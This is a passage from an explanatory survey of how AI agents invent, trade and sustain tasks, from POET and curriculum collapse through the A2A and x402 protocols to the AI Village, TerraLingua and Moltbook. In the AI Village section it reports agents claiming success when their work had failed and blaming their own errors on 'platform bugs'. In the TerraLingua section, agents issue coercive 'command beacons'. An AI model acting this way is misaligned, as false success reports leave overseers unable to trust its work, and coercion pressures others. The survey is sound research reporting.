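Without the third step, copying walkers between courses, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest category. In one case, a walker had learned to shuffle in a crouch on flat ground. The system copied it to a course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. The system later copied the upright walker back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349. The crouching walker scored 309 with the same amount of training.

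More direct methods also failed on those courses. When Wang and colleagues trained new walkers directly on three difficult courses that POET had invented and solved, the best score was 39.6. The walkers learned to stop in front of obstacles because they lost 100 points for falling. Walkers trained on a gradual series of courses leading straight to the target also fell well short on the harder targets. A task can therefore be useful as a step towards another task, and it may be impossible to know this when choosing it.

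POET's courses differed only in the height of stumps, the width of gaps, the height and number of steps, and the roughness of the ground. People had chosen these features and set their maximum values. A follow-up, *Enhanced POET* (2020), says that the original had trouble balancing creativity and optimization.

### PAIRED and OMNI

PAIRED, introduced in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), uses two solvers to find tasks that are hard but possible. A proposer builds an environment, and both solvers, the protagonist and the antagonist, attempt it. The proposer's reward is the regret, which PAIRED estimates as the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's.

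Suppose the antagonist escapes from a maze in nine of ten attempts and the protagonist in two. If each escape scores 1, the regret is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Regret is zero for a maze with no exit, because neither solver escapes, and for an empty room, because both do. This removes the reward for gibberish that caused problems in Language Self-Play. As the protagonist masters simple mazes, the proposer has to build more complex ones to get any reward. The method relies on the two solvers having different abilities, because a maze that has an exit but defeats both of them also gives zero regret.

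*OMNI* (2023) addresses a different problem, which is that far too many tasks are learnable. A household robot could learn to put a cup one centimetre further to the left, then two centimetres, and so on. OMNI favours tasks that the agent can currently learn and a language model rates as interesting. Nobody can write a formula for what people find interesting, but the reasoning is that a language model has learned a sense of it from vast amounts of human writing.

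In a later version, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), the system writes each task's environment as computer code, compares the task with the most similar ones in its archive, and asks a model whether the new task is different in an interesting way. The paper compares this to researchers checking the literature before they publish. The check relies on human taste as the model has learned it, so it can also pass on the model's blind spots.

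A nightly backup would fail all four of these selection rules because the solver can already do it, it is too easy, two competent solvers would do it equally well, and the solver would learn nothing from it. The rules are meant for selecting practice tasks, so an agent choosing real work needs a different standard.

### Autocurricula and open-endedness

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) describes how new problems can appear without anyone proposing them. It begins with a person alone at a 19-by-19 board, using black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to put stones all along the edge, after which there is nothing more to learn. Giving an opponent white stones turns this into something like Go, in which every good strategy creates a new problem for the other player.

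Leibo and colleagues use the term autocurriculum for a sequence of challenges in which agents solve one social problem and thereby create the next. Spammers and the makers of spam filters, for example, have been adapting to each other for decades. Leibo and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about what sometimes happens, and say that the challenges may grow more complex under certain conditions. The challenges could also repeat, as when two rock-paper-scissors players keep adapting to each other's last choice. Wang and colleagues add that the game limits what a system can learn, because no amount of competition at Go will teach it to write poetry unless the environment changes as well.

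*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) gives a definition that covers all these systems. A system is open-ended, for a particular observer, if the things it produces are both novel and learnable. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's average error in predicting the system's T-th product after seeing the first t:

- The products are novel if, for any fixed t, there is always a later product that is harder to predict. For every T there is a later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
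- They are learnable if seeing more of the history makes a given product easier to predict. Whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

Coin tosses offer neither novelty nor anything to learn, because later tosses are no harder to predict than earlier ones and seeing more of them doesn't help predict the next. An endless series of sums also lacks novelty, even if no sum ever repeats, because the millionth is no more surprising than the tenth.

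Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. A series of physics papers might be open-ended for a physicist but meaningless to a child. The observer can be a person, a language model, or even the system itself, though it would then be judging its own novelty. It is unclear whether all reasonable observers would agree. According to the paper, novelty and learnability do not guarantee coverage, so a system could keep producing surprises in one small area and never leave it. The definition also does not require the results to be useful.

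### Curriculum collapse

Proposers are often far from open-ended. Once they find a type of problem that earns a good reward, they repeat it with different numbers. Researchers call this curriculum collapse.

*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) measured how R-Zero's training changed the variety of its mathematics questions. Mishra used an embedding model, which converts texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists, to sort about 12,500 existing problems into 128 groups, then counted how many of these groups a proposer's questions fell into. Questions from the untrained model covered 89 groups. After R-Zero's training, they covered only 65, and a single group contained 951 questions.

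Almost all of those 951 were about when one polynomial divides another. One was to find the smallest positive whole number n such that xⁿ + xⁿ⁻¹ + … + x + 1 is divisible by x² + x + 1. The answer is 2, because the two expressions are then identical. Another was to find the smallest such n for xⁿ + 1, which is never divisible by x² + x + 1, so that problem has no answer.

R-Zero penalizes similar questions, but it compares only their wording, and only within a batch. *R-Diverse* (2026) calls the result a "diversity illusion", in which differently worded questions pose the same underlying problem. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly all of the collapse in diversity happened between the first and second rounds of training, while a standard measure of word overlap stayed flat. The collapse did show up in a count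 of distinct question types and in an estimate of how much a model could learn from the questions.

They suspect that the cause is a difference between language and games. In a game with fixed rules, a position is generally hard because it demands good strategy. But a solver can fail a question in ordinary language just because of how it is phrased, so the proposer can earn its reward without finding a deep problem.

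Mishra's remedy is to pay more for neglected topics. The proposer's difficulty reward is multiplied by

1 + 5e^(−n/m),

where n is a running count of questions in the same group and m is the average count for all groups. A question in an empty group earns six times the basic reward, one in an average group about 2.8 times, and one in a very crowded group hardly more than the basic amount. Questions that are too easy or too hard still earn nothing. With this reward, and a proposer restarted from the latest solver in each round, the questions covered 107 groups. The solver's score on a set of 500 competition problems rose from 79.6% with R-Zero to 81.0%.

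That gain is small, and it depends on the 5 in the formula. When Mishra replaced it with 1 or 8, the score fell below R-Zero's. The improvement in coverage may also look larger than it is, because the same embedding model was used both to reward diversity and to measure it. The 128 groups came from existing problems, so the reward can't encourage kinds of mathematics that those problems lack.

Dineen and colleagues made it harder for the proposer to repeat itself by blocking a random quarter of its vocabulary, with different words and word fragments blocked in each batch. With an 8-billion-weight model, this raised the solver's average score on six mathematics tests from 39.4% to 43.8%. With a 4-billion-weight model, it lowered the average from 38.3% to 36.5%, though blocking only 15% helped slightly. They also had another model check the answers, and trained a new solver only on questions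 whose answers it confirmed. The more varied set of questions still produced the better solver, which is good evidence that the variety itself helped.

Other findings suggest that training the proposer contributes to the problem. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that the output of Absolute Zero's model became less varied during training, but more slowly when the proposer was frozen. In *Survive or Collapse* (2026), removing the filter on which problems enter training caused an irreversible breakdown under every reward design tested. Variety need not make problems easier. With R-Diverse, the first-round solver solved 55% of the first round's questions but only 41% of the fifth round's.

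### AutoPlay and Daedalus

A proposer can also find new material by using software. *Scaling Synthetic Task Generation for Agents via Exploration* (Ramrakhya, Szot and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called AutoPlay. A model first clicks through an app without an assigned task, using summaries of its earlier visits to look for screens and functions it has not yet tried. Another model then reads the record and writes tasks, following guidelines that people wrote, such as one that asks for tasks that create, edit or delete items found in the app.

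AutoPlay wrote about 20,000 tasks for 20 Android apps and 10,000 for 13 desktop apps on Ubuntu Linux. An agent attempted them, and a model judged about 8,000 attempts on Android and 3,500 on Ubuntu successful. Some of the other tasks were impossible and some were too hard for the agent, but the totals don't show how many of each. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on the successful attempts raised its success rate from 19.5% to 40.1% on AndroidWorld, a human-made set of phone tasks, and from 3.7% to 11.4% on a similar set of desktop tasks.

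Ramrakhya and colleagues then compared AutoPlay with other ways of writing 5,000 Android tasks. The last column gives the AndroidWorld success rate of a model trained on each method's results.

| How the system wrote tasks | Tasks completed | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| From descriptions and opening screens | 21.3% | 28.8% |
| By chaining short steps as it went | 56.4% | 21.6% |
| Free exploration, no guidelines | 43.5% | 26.7% |
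| Free exploration and guidelines | 46.0% | 38.2% |

The method with the most achievable tasks produced the worst agent. Its tasks were easier and more alike, so the agent completed many of them but learned little that it could use elsewhere.

The system in *Daedalus* (Edy, Conti and colleagues, 2026) uses self-made tasks to write advice for an agent without changing the agent's weights. An explorer studies the environment, proposes a task and completes it to show that it is possible. A solver then tries it. After each failure, another model writes or revises a piece of advice, and the solver starts again with that advice in its prompt. The system keeps the advice only if the solver then succeeds three times in a row. The explorer makes the task harder if the solver never fails, and easier if it fails eight times in total. A task is therefore worth keeping if it exposes a mistake that the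 solver can learn to avoid.

After 90 practice sessions on AppWorld, the set of simulated apps that Explorer-Zero also used, the advice raised an agent's success rate from 44.3% to 60.2%. It added 10.0 points on customer-service tasks and 4.3 on business workflows. Performance on AppWorld declined when Edy and colleagues continued past 90 sessions, partly because merging so many pieces of advice made it unclear when each one applied.

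Nine models attempted 81 of the generated tasks and the official AppWorld test, as a check on whether the generated tasks resembled work that people had chosen. In 34 of the 36 pairs of models, the same model scored higher on both sets. This is encouraging evidence that the generated tasks are relevant, although the apps themselves were built to imitate everyday human activities.

### Do models only recombine human tasks?

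A sceptic could say that language models merely rearrange tasks people have already written, and there is some evidence for this. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) notes that proposers tend to favour tidy tasks close to their training data and neglect rarer ones that involve subtle metaphors or unusual logical paradoxes. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports that when language models talk to themselves at length, the conversations similarly end up in much the same state whatever the topic. R-Zero's polynomials are another example of this pattern.

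A task made of familiar parts can still have an answer that nobody knows. The maintenance agent's request for date tests combined leap years, missing data and software bugs, all familiar topics. But the agent learned something new from the code, which was that this library crashed on 29 February. AutoPlay's results also support this. When the proposer did not explore the apps, it often invented details that did not exist in them, and the agent attempting its tasks completed fewer than half as many.

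Contact with an environment isn't enough by itself. When Edy and colleagues derived advice from a single long exploration, with no solver attempting tasks, the agent's success rate on AppWorld fell from 44.3% to 35.7%. Advice drawn from the solver's attempts raised it to 54.5%, even before they added the test of three successes in a row. The useful information came mostly from attempting specific tasks and finding out whether the attempts worked.

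The objection applies more strongly to deciding which tasks are worth doing. People no longer wrote AutoPlay's tasks, but they still decided which kinds counted by writing its guidelines. Removing the guidelines hardly changed how many tasks the agent could complete, but it lowered the trained model's score by 11.5 points. On the desktop, AutoPlay wrote too few tasks involving several apps, scripts or web searches, which Ramrakhya and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in the guidelines.

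An agent might also learn some of this from its surroundings. The maintenance agent can find the bug by reading code, but to know whether the bug matters, it would have to check how often its users' documents contain 29 February without a year.

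## How tasks travel between separate agents and keep activity going

The maintenance agent probably can't read its users' documents, so it would have to ask agents at other companies how often the documents contain 29 February without a year. Each of those agents has its own memory, instructions and budget. It may be busy, refuse the work or charge for it, and the maintenance agent may not know that it exists. Training loops avoid these problems because a single program runs the proposer and then the solver, and the solver attempts whatever it receives.

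One agent can pass a task to another by asking it directly, by posting the task on a shared board that any agent can read and write to, or by offering it in a market where bids determine who does the work. Real systems often combine these methods.

### Direct requests and the Contract Net

Computers were assigning one another tasks long before language models existed. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes how computers in a network can divide work without a central controller or shared memory. The computer that assigns a task is the manager, and the one that carries it out is the contractor. Any computer can take either role, and often has both at once for different tasks.

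Smith's example is a simulated network of sensors that maps vehicle traffic over a large area. Computer 25 can process signals but has no sensors of its own, so it needs other computers to collect the data:

1. Announcement: Computer 25 broadcasts a short description of the task. The message also states who may bid (computers in area A that have a sensor), what a bid must contain, and the deadline.
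2. Bid: Computers that qualify compare the announcements they have received, and in this case prefer the nearest manager. Computer 42 replies with its position and a list of its three sensors.
3. Award: Computer 25 looks for a set of bidders that covers its area with a suitable mix of sensors. It awards computer 42 a contract to use two of its three.
4. Report: Computer 42 sends back the results, either at the end or in instalments.

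The bid describes only what the bidder can offer, not a price, and both sides get to choose. If nobody bids, the manager can ask the others whether they are busy, are unqualified or prefer another task. A manager that already knows the right contractor can skip the first two steps and send a "directed award", which the contractor may refuse with a reason. The maintenance agent's request to the testing agent was essentially a directed award.

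A contractor can also split up its task and announce the pieces as new contracts that it manages, so one task can start a long chain of others. If the original manager cancels the contract, the contractor must also end its outstanding subcontracts. The first manager can therefore stop the whole chain, but only because one designer programmed every computer to follow this rule. The owners of the maintenance and testing agents have not agreed on such a rule.

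### What newer protocols add

In the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), each agent publishes an "agent card", a file at a standard web address that lists its skills and explains how to reach it and log in. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), the design assumes that the other agent is opaque. The sender sees the card and the state of its task, but not the other agent's model, memory, tools or plan. A task can pause while the agent waits for more information or permission. A2A has no standard form for a bid, so an agent that wants competing offers has to collect them through ordinary messages.

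Version 1.0, from March 2026, added signed cards, which let an agent check an unfamiliar agent's identity before sending it work. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support the protocol, and lists uses in supply chains, finance and phones. Huawei's phone assistant, Celia, uses it to hand long-running tasks to agents inside other apps. This is mostly delegation, since the phone's owner normally makes the first request.

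Other protocols let agents pay each other. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) compares four of them. Google's AP2 verifies that a user authorised an agent's purchase, and ACP, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, lets people buy things in a conversation with an assistant. MPP, from Stripe and Tempo, and x402 handle payments between machines.

An x402 payment is part of an ordinary web request. The buyer's software asks a server for something, such as a database search, and the server answers with the code 402, "Payment Required", and a price. The software repeats the request with a signed authorisation. An intermediary called a facilitator checks the signature and records the transfer on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. In the version that the Agentic AI Foundation's *402 Payment Required* describes, the server then reports the settlement to the buyer. Hodge notes that no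 person approves the payment. Nearly all of the money is USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar.

This makes very small purchases practical. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* explains that a fixed card fee would far exceed a payment of a fraction of a cent. It also warns that there is no settled way to reverse a payment once money has moved through a chain of agents. Card companies are still building for machine buyers. Roberts (2026), in *AI agents are shopping like never before*, reports on Mastercard's "Pay for Machines" and quotes the company's head of product, who calls the arrival of personal agents such as Meta's Muse a "turning point".

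The maintenance agent could use A2A to find a testing agent its owner had never dealt with, and x402 to pay for the tests. The owner would then control the activity mainly by setting a budget.

### Shared boards

The agent could also post its request on a board: "Library crashes on 29 February without a year, tests wanted." Any agent with access could take the task, perhaps weeks later. The two agents do not need to know about each other or run at the same time.

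A board can also hold the results, which lets more agents create follow-up tasks. After a direct request, only the sender sees the finished tests, so only the sender can follow up on them. On a board, a third agent might read them and post a task to check other date libraries for the same bug. However, several agents may post or attempt the same task, while another task waits because no agent has agreed to do it. A central resource can also become a bottleneck, which is why Smith avoided common storage.

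Only one program used BabyAGI's to-do list, whereas agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, can post things publicly for one another.

*Diagon* (2026) is a test system for labour markets made up of agents. Each agent receives tasks from its principal, the party it works for, and must post them on a board because the rules forbid it to do them itself. Other agents bid for the work. After the winner delivers, the poster reviews the result and pays between half of the winning bid and the full amount. The payment then goes on both agents' records. At regular intervals, the system removes the poorest agent and copies the richest. The tasks still come from outside, so *Diagon* tests how agents exchange work but not how they invent it.

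### Economy of Minds

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses an auction to choose which agent acts next. The agents all run on the same language model but have different instructions. Each has a wake-up condition, a description of what to do, a fixed bid and some money.

At every step, the agents check their wake-up conditions against the current state of the problem. Those whose conditions hold enter the auction, and the highest bidder acts. It pays its bid b to the agent that acted just before it and keeps any reward r that its action earns, so its wealth changes from W to W − b + r. The first agent to act pays its bid to the system.

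Suppose a planner bids 2, an executor bids 3 and a verifier bids 4. They act in that order on a mathematics problem, and a correct answer earns 10.

| Agent | Pays | Receives from next agent | Net if answer is right | Net if answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2 | 3 | +1 | +1 |
| Executor | 3 | 4 | +1 | +1 |
| Verifier | 4 | Nothing | +6 | −4 |

The planner never receives the reward itself, but it profits by leaving the problem in a state that the executor will pay to work on. A wrong answer at first costs only the verifier. If the answers keep being wrong, the verifier goes bankrupt, the executor loses its buyer, and the losses begin to spread back along the chain. Because profits and losses reach the agents this way, nobody has to judge how much each step contributed.

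Between problems, every agent pays rent, and the system deletes any agent whose balance is below zero. It replaces them with altered copies of rich agents and corrected versions of bankrupt ones. A new agent bids slightly more than its highest competitor in the first auction it can enter, so it always gets at least one chance to act. Because bids never change, it keeps beating those competitors until it runs out of money or a newer agent outbids it.

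Qi and colleagues tried this on mathematics, financial research, scientific research, chip design and a problem in moving data cheaply between computers. In mathematics, agents that could write only short outputs improved from 15.9% to an average of 43.9%, still below the 51.9% scored by a single agent without that limit. The headline result of 57.0% came from the best run.

The financial results are more convincing. Each agent could use only one of four tools, yet the group averaged 52.5%, compared with 45.0% for a single agent with all four. The group averaged 48.0% without the auction, 33.5% without the copies of rich agents, and 26.0% without the corrected versions of bankrupt ones. Replacing agents therefore seems to have mattered much more than the auction. Qi and colleagues also added an agent with all the tools to see whether it would take over. Its copies multiplied briefly and then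 died out, leaving one, while the single-tool agents kept spreading.

In this system, the planner changes what the other agents see, which activates any agent waiting for such a change. The agents never write requests to one another. The researchers supply every problem and reward. If no agent's condition for acting is met, the attempt ends or nothing happens, so the system can't find new work on its own.

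Markets can also save money. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), agents with separate collections of documents sell information to another agent that writes the final answer. All of them run on a cheap model. The market achieved 82% of the accuracy gain from switching to a much stronger model, at about a tenth of the cost. However, agents may trade less well than people. In the experiments in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026), agents' markets approached stable prices more slowly than human markets, or never did.

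### Sandbox economies

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. They describe such economies along two dimensions:

- Origin: an intentional economy is one that somebody builds for a purpose, such as safe experiments. An emergent one grows up by itself as people adopt agents.
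- Permeability: in a permeable economy, events inside can affect the human economy outside, and the reverse. An impermeable one is sealed off.

Economy of Minds is intentional and almost impermeable. Its money buys only the right to act, and a bankruptcy inside it harms nobody. Trade between the maintenance agent and the testing agent would be emergent, because two companies happened to have agents, and permeable, because the tests change software that people use. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a fully permeable, emergent sandbox is just AI agents taking part in the ordinary economy. They keep the word "sandbox" to compare this outcome with the alternatives.

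Tomašev and colleagues expect the agent economy to be permeable by default, because no single actor controls how open it is. One bank could forbid its agents to pay outside agents, but that would do little if its competitors allowed it. Many organisations would have to act together to seal off the agent economy, which is hard to arrange. Sealing it completely would also make it useless, so the practical question is how much to let through. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents could have their own currency, with some human oversight of its exchange for ordinary money. They worry about something like the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that researchers mostly attribute to automated trading.

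Permeability also affects how long activity can last. Agents in a sealed economy can use only the computing time that its builders provide, whereas agents in a permeable one can earn money from outside customers and buy more computing time. Tomašev and colleagues give an example in which one need produces two paid tasks. One robot pays another to do a job nearby, and the second robot pays an online agent for information about whether the price is fair.

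### What wakes an agent

An agent that has finished its work does nothing until something starts it again. If only a person can do that, every chain of tasks waits for a person at each step. Suppose the testing agent finishes at three in the morning and finds two more faults. Without an automatic start, the results stay in a file until the engineer opens it. The nightly timer would start the maintenance agent at two the next morning, but an event, such as the arrival of the results, could start it within seconds.

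A chain of twenty tasks takes about twenty days if each task waits for a nightly timer. If each result immediately starts the next agent and every task takes ten minutes, the chain takes three hours and twenty minutes.

The systems described above all have a way to wake agents. In the Contract Net, an idle computer checks whether to bid whenever a new announcement arrives or a deadline passes. In Economy of Minds, every agent has its own wake-up condition. Ghumare lists three ways an A2A client can learn that a task has progressed. It can check repeatedly, hold a connection open for updates, or register a web address to which the other agent sends a notice. The last method works even when the client isn't connected, but the notice leads to new work only if the software that receives it also starts the agent.

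An owner can therefore stop an agent from beginning new work by switching off its timers and event triggers.

### When activity sustains itself

Waking agents automatically allows a chain of tasks to continue, but the chain will still die out unless finished tasks lead to enough new ones. The follow-up rate is the average number of completed tasks that each completed task leads to.

Suppose that each completed task leads agents to propose 4 more, that other agents accept 40% of the proposals, and that they complete half of the tasks they accept. The follow-up rate is then

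4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

The standard mathematical model for this is a branching process, which also describes how family names and infections spread. One starting task leads to an average of 0.8 completed tasks in the first round, 0.8² = 0.64 in the second, and 0.8ⁿ in round n. Counting the starting task, the total is

1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5.

If agents accept 60% of the proposals, the follow-up rate is 1.2. The twentieth round then has an average of about 38 tasks (1.2²⁰) for each starting task, and the number keeps growing until money, computing power or willing solvers run out.

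| Proposals accepted | Follow-up rate | Average tasks in round 20 | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.8 | 0.01 | 5 |
| 45% | 0.9 | 0.12 | 10 |
| 49% | 0.98 | 0.67 | 50 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 38 | No limit within the model |

The threshold is a follow-up rate of 1, and small changes near it have a large effect on the total number of tasks. Raising acceptance from 40% to 45% adds five tasks to the average total, while raising it from 45% to 49% adds forty.

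A chain can die out even when the rate is above 1. At 60% acceptance, each proposal has a 30% chance of becoming a completed task. If the four proposals succeed or fail independently, all of them fail about 24% of the time, and the chain ends at once. About 60% of chains eventually die out. Those still active in the twentieth round average about 95 tasks in that round, so the same conditions can produce very little activity or rapid growth.

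A larger budget delays the limit only briefly. At a rate of 1.2, money for 10,000 tasks would run out in about the forty-first round, and doubling the budget would add only about four rounds.

Activity can also continue indefinitely at a follow-up rate below 1 if something keeps starting new chains. Suppose a timer leads to one completed task each night and the follow-up rate is 0.8. Every chain dies out, but the system settles at an average of five completed tasks a night for as long as somebody pays for it. An outsider who saw only the steady activity might wrongly conclude that it was sustaining itself.

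### What the calculation leaves out

Real agents would often duplicate work. If a quarter of the completed tasks repeat earlier ones and lead to nothing new, a follow-up rate of 1.2 falls to 0.9, and chains that seemed likely to grow will die out. Shared boards could reduce duplication, because agents can check what others have already posted, or increase it, because they can all respond to the same post.

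The rates would also change over time. The maintenance agent might find ten bugs in its first week and none in its tenth, and solvers would accept fewer tasks as their budgets ran down. Better AI models might complete more of the tasks they accept, raising the rate. Chains also affect one another. If hundreds of agents rely on one popular testing service and it goes offline, acceptance falls for all of them. The model also leaves out failed tasks, though an agent whose task fails may well ask another agent for help.

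A high follow-up rate also does not mean that the work is useful. Two agents that keep renaming a file, each undoing the other's change, have a follow-up rate of exactly 1.

A count of completed tasks doesn't show how many follow-ups each task produces. A million tasks could come from a million separate starts with no follow-ups, or from 10,000 starts with an average of 0.99 follow-ups per task. Payment counts are similarly ambiguous. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, made on the Base blockchain between September 2025 and June 2026. In 21% of them, money went from an account to itself or around a closed loop. Another 64% were between accounts that appeared to be connected, for example because the same source had funded them. Some of these payments could be a legitimate company's internal transfers,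 but they are not evidence of independent agents buying from one another.

The biggest rises and falls in the number of payments came mostly from operators switching their own campaigns on and off, so they are weak evidence of whether tasks were leading to other tasks. High counts are also cheap to produce. Ling and colleagues estimate that anyone could reproduce the entire total for about $356,000 in transaction fees, which the facilitators would pay. Few sellers succeeded. Some 25,000 services advertised on Base had only 811 different recipients, of which 249 had ever earned $10 or more.

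After removing suspicious payments on three blockchains, Hodge estimated that between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining $25.6 million came from AI agents. The true share could be higher, because his tests count an agent as an ordinary script if it keeps buying one service at the same price. A program on a timer and an agent that has just generated a new task leave identical records on the blockchain.

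## What groups of agents do when they choose their own work

Researchers who run a group of agents themselves, or collect everything the agents publish, can compare the instructions people gave with the work the agents did. They can learn much more this way than from payment records. In the cases below, the instructions range from almost nothing to one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

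### Free weeks in the AI Village

AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks what AI systems can do, runs a public experiment called the AI Village. Each agent has its own virtual computer and memory file, and can use a shared group chat, email and online documents. The experiment began in April 2025 with four agents working two hours a day. It now has 27 agents working eight hours a day, according to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The organisers usually set a goal for one to three weeks, such as opening merchandise stores or reducing global poverty, but every few weeks they let the agents choose their own.

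A free week works much like any other, except that the goal is an invitation to pick one. The agent's prompt contains the current goal, recent chat messages and its memory file. After 40 actions, the agent decides what to add to that file.

AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to* describes a week in August 2025 when the agents could choose their own work. One agent played the number puzzle 2048, another wrote an eight-article newsletter about AI, and most of the group spent much of the week documenting "platform bugs" that were probably their own mistakes. Later invitations to choose their own work came with conditions. The table below draws on AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025), *Each agent* (2025) and *Pick your own goal* (2026), which cover weeks when the agents worked three or four hours a day.

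| Free week | What the organisers added | Some of what the agents chose |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | No documents or spreadsheets, and no reporting of supposed bugs | Computer-generated art, a bot to fetch NASA's astronomy picture of the day, a news digest |
| December 2025 | Nothing left over from the previous goal, plus an optional side task of clearing their inboxes | A dashboard of the Village's activity, philosophical letters to humans, clearing their inboxes |
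| February 2026 | Something new, and no sleeping, waiting or monitoring | A time capsule, an operations handbook, essays on how agents work together, a log of the Village's history |

These additions affected the agents' work. In December, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 adopted the optional side task as their main goal. Two Gemini agents began that week by cataloguing supposed faults in their computers, and stopped only when an organiser told them that most of the faults were their own errors. In October, when documents were not allowed, the agents made more art and software, although Claude Opus 4.1 still wrote an AI governance framework and a retrospective on the Village's first 190 days.

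The February invitation did not forbid documents, and the agents wrote many. Their handbook grew from 7 sections to more than 45 in a day. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which joined that week, wrote 52 essays and remarked that nobody had read all of the first 51. Much of the week's work was about the Village. One likely reason is that the agents' prompts consist largely of Village chat and memories, so they have more material on the Village than on any other subject.

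The clearest example of agents setting tasks for one another came at the end of that week. Without a request from any organiser, Claude Opus 4.6 started a log of events in the Village's history. Other agents searched old transcripts for different periods and announced which entry numbers they had taken, to avoid overwriting one another's work. The log grew from 276 to 487 events in two days.

The finished entries led to more work. The agents noticed that the log placed the Village's first day in January 2025 instead of April, and that 84% of its dates were approximate. They gathered more than 100 reliable dates from the transcripts and worked out a formula for the rest. GPT-5.2 then found 34 events with wrong dates, and Claude Haiku 4.5 found 24 that the formula had missed. GPT-5.2 also discovered that the automatic update was changing a file that the public page didn't use, and another agent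 fixed this in a minute. As on BabyAGI's to-do list, each task depended on the results of earlier ones.

People still supplied the computers, the accounts and the invitation, and they ended the week. They also helped the agents. The agents had believed for weeks that only administrators could publish web pages from the Village's code repositories, until one found an organiser's comment explaining that agents could do it themselves. The evidence also has limits, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the weekly summaries, which AI Digest warns may contain inaccuracies, and the agents often reported success when their work had failed.

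### TerraLingua

TerraLingua is a simulated world built by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin. Agents in its standard version receive little more than the rules of the world and a description of their own situation, whereas the AI Village's agents are invited to choose a goal.

*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a 50-by-50 grid on which 20 agents start with 50 units of energy each. An agent loses energy at every step and gains it by finding food. It dies when its energy runs out or after 100 steps. At each step it can take one action, such as moving, giving energy to a neighbour, stealing energy from one, or spending energy to create a new agent. It can also write an artifact, a short text that stays in the world for other agents to read, change or destroy. All the agents run on the same open model with 32 billion parameters but have different personality profiles,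 which their offspring inherit with random changes.

Some agents used messages and artifacts to set tasks for others. One agent created a "contribution_reward" artifact and offered 5 units of energy to anyone who reported a new source of food. This was a complete task because anyone could check whether the food was there. Agents also used artifacts to give orders, such as a "command beacon" that required all agents to report to a certain square or face "decisive action". Later artifacts contained appeals to ignore such mandates.

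The researchers ran each version of the world five times, for up to 3,000 steps. These are the averages for six of the eight versions:

| Version | Steps until the population died out or the run ended | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| No guidance beyond the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.33 |
| Encouragement to be creative | 108 | 9.62 |
| Memory of the last 20 steps | 755 | 2.84 |
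| Plentiful food and the same longer memory | 419 | 3.70 |
| Artifacts that no agent can read | 2,251 | 3.29 |

Encouraging creativity nearly doubled the number of artifacts per agent, but the populations lasted only 108 steps on average. No agent can live longer than 100 steps, so these populations barely outlasted their founders. For each agent, the analysis recorded 4.22 instances of making artifacts, 0.25 of looking for food and 0.018 of reproducing. The agents were so busy with the work the prompt encouraged that they neglected what they needed to survive. Nothing in the instructions told them to stop eating, so this is a small example of how a vague goal can crowd out tasks that nobody thought to mention.

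When agents could read artifacts, they often built on earlier ones. In one run, notes about first meetings led to proposals for cooperation, then to rules for sharing energy, and finally to a master plan that also used other agents' maps of food. The longest such chain in each standard run averaged 175 artifacts. When agents could write but not read artifacts, chains stayed short, and groups showed the least division of labour and shared memory. Kozobarich concludes that artifacts matter only when agents reuse them, and sees the same pattern in the AI Village, where agents write guides and histories that later agents don't consult.

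That conclusion holds for cooperation but not for survival, because the populations that couldn't read artifacts lived the longest. The researchers suggest that these agents had less to think about. The same explanation would fit the poor results with longer memories. However, each version was run only five times, and the runs varied widely in length.

Most of the artifacts were also repetitive. The researchers had a Claude model score each one for novelty against all the earlier ones, and most scored zero. In the standard world, only about 1 in 500 scored as highly novel. A group of agents can therefore produce long chains of related work that adds very little new.

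The agents in TerraLingua chose their activities without human input, but the researchers designed almost everything else, including the available actions, the food supply, what agents had to give up to reproduce, and the range of personalities. The researchers' rules also made agents able to die, which gave them a reason to look for food and cooperate.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site similar to Reddit, opened to AI agents in late January 2026. More than 150,000 agents registered within 72 hours, and by 31 January they were publishing nearly 43,000 posts a day in over 2,200 communities. Some posters claimed to be conscious, and others founded a religion about crustaceans. Many people took this as a sign of what agents do when left alone.

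Agents join the site through OpenClaw, open-source software that runs an agent with a lasting identity and a schedule. Every four hours or more, a "heartbeat" wakes the agent to read some posts and decide whether to write anything, after which it goes dormant until the next check. Between checks, it can respond at once when somebody mentions it. People can also tell an agent to post at any time, and a post written on request looks much like one the agent wrote by itself.

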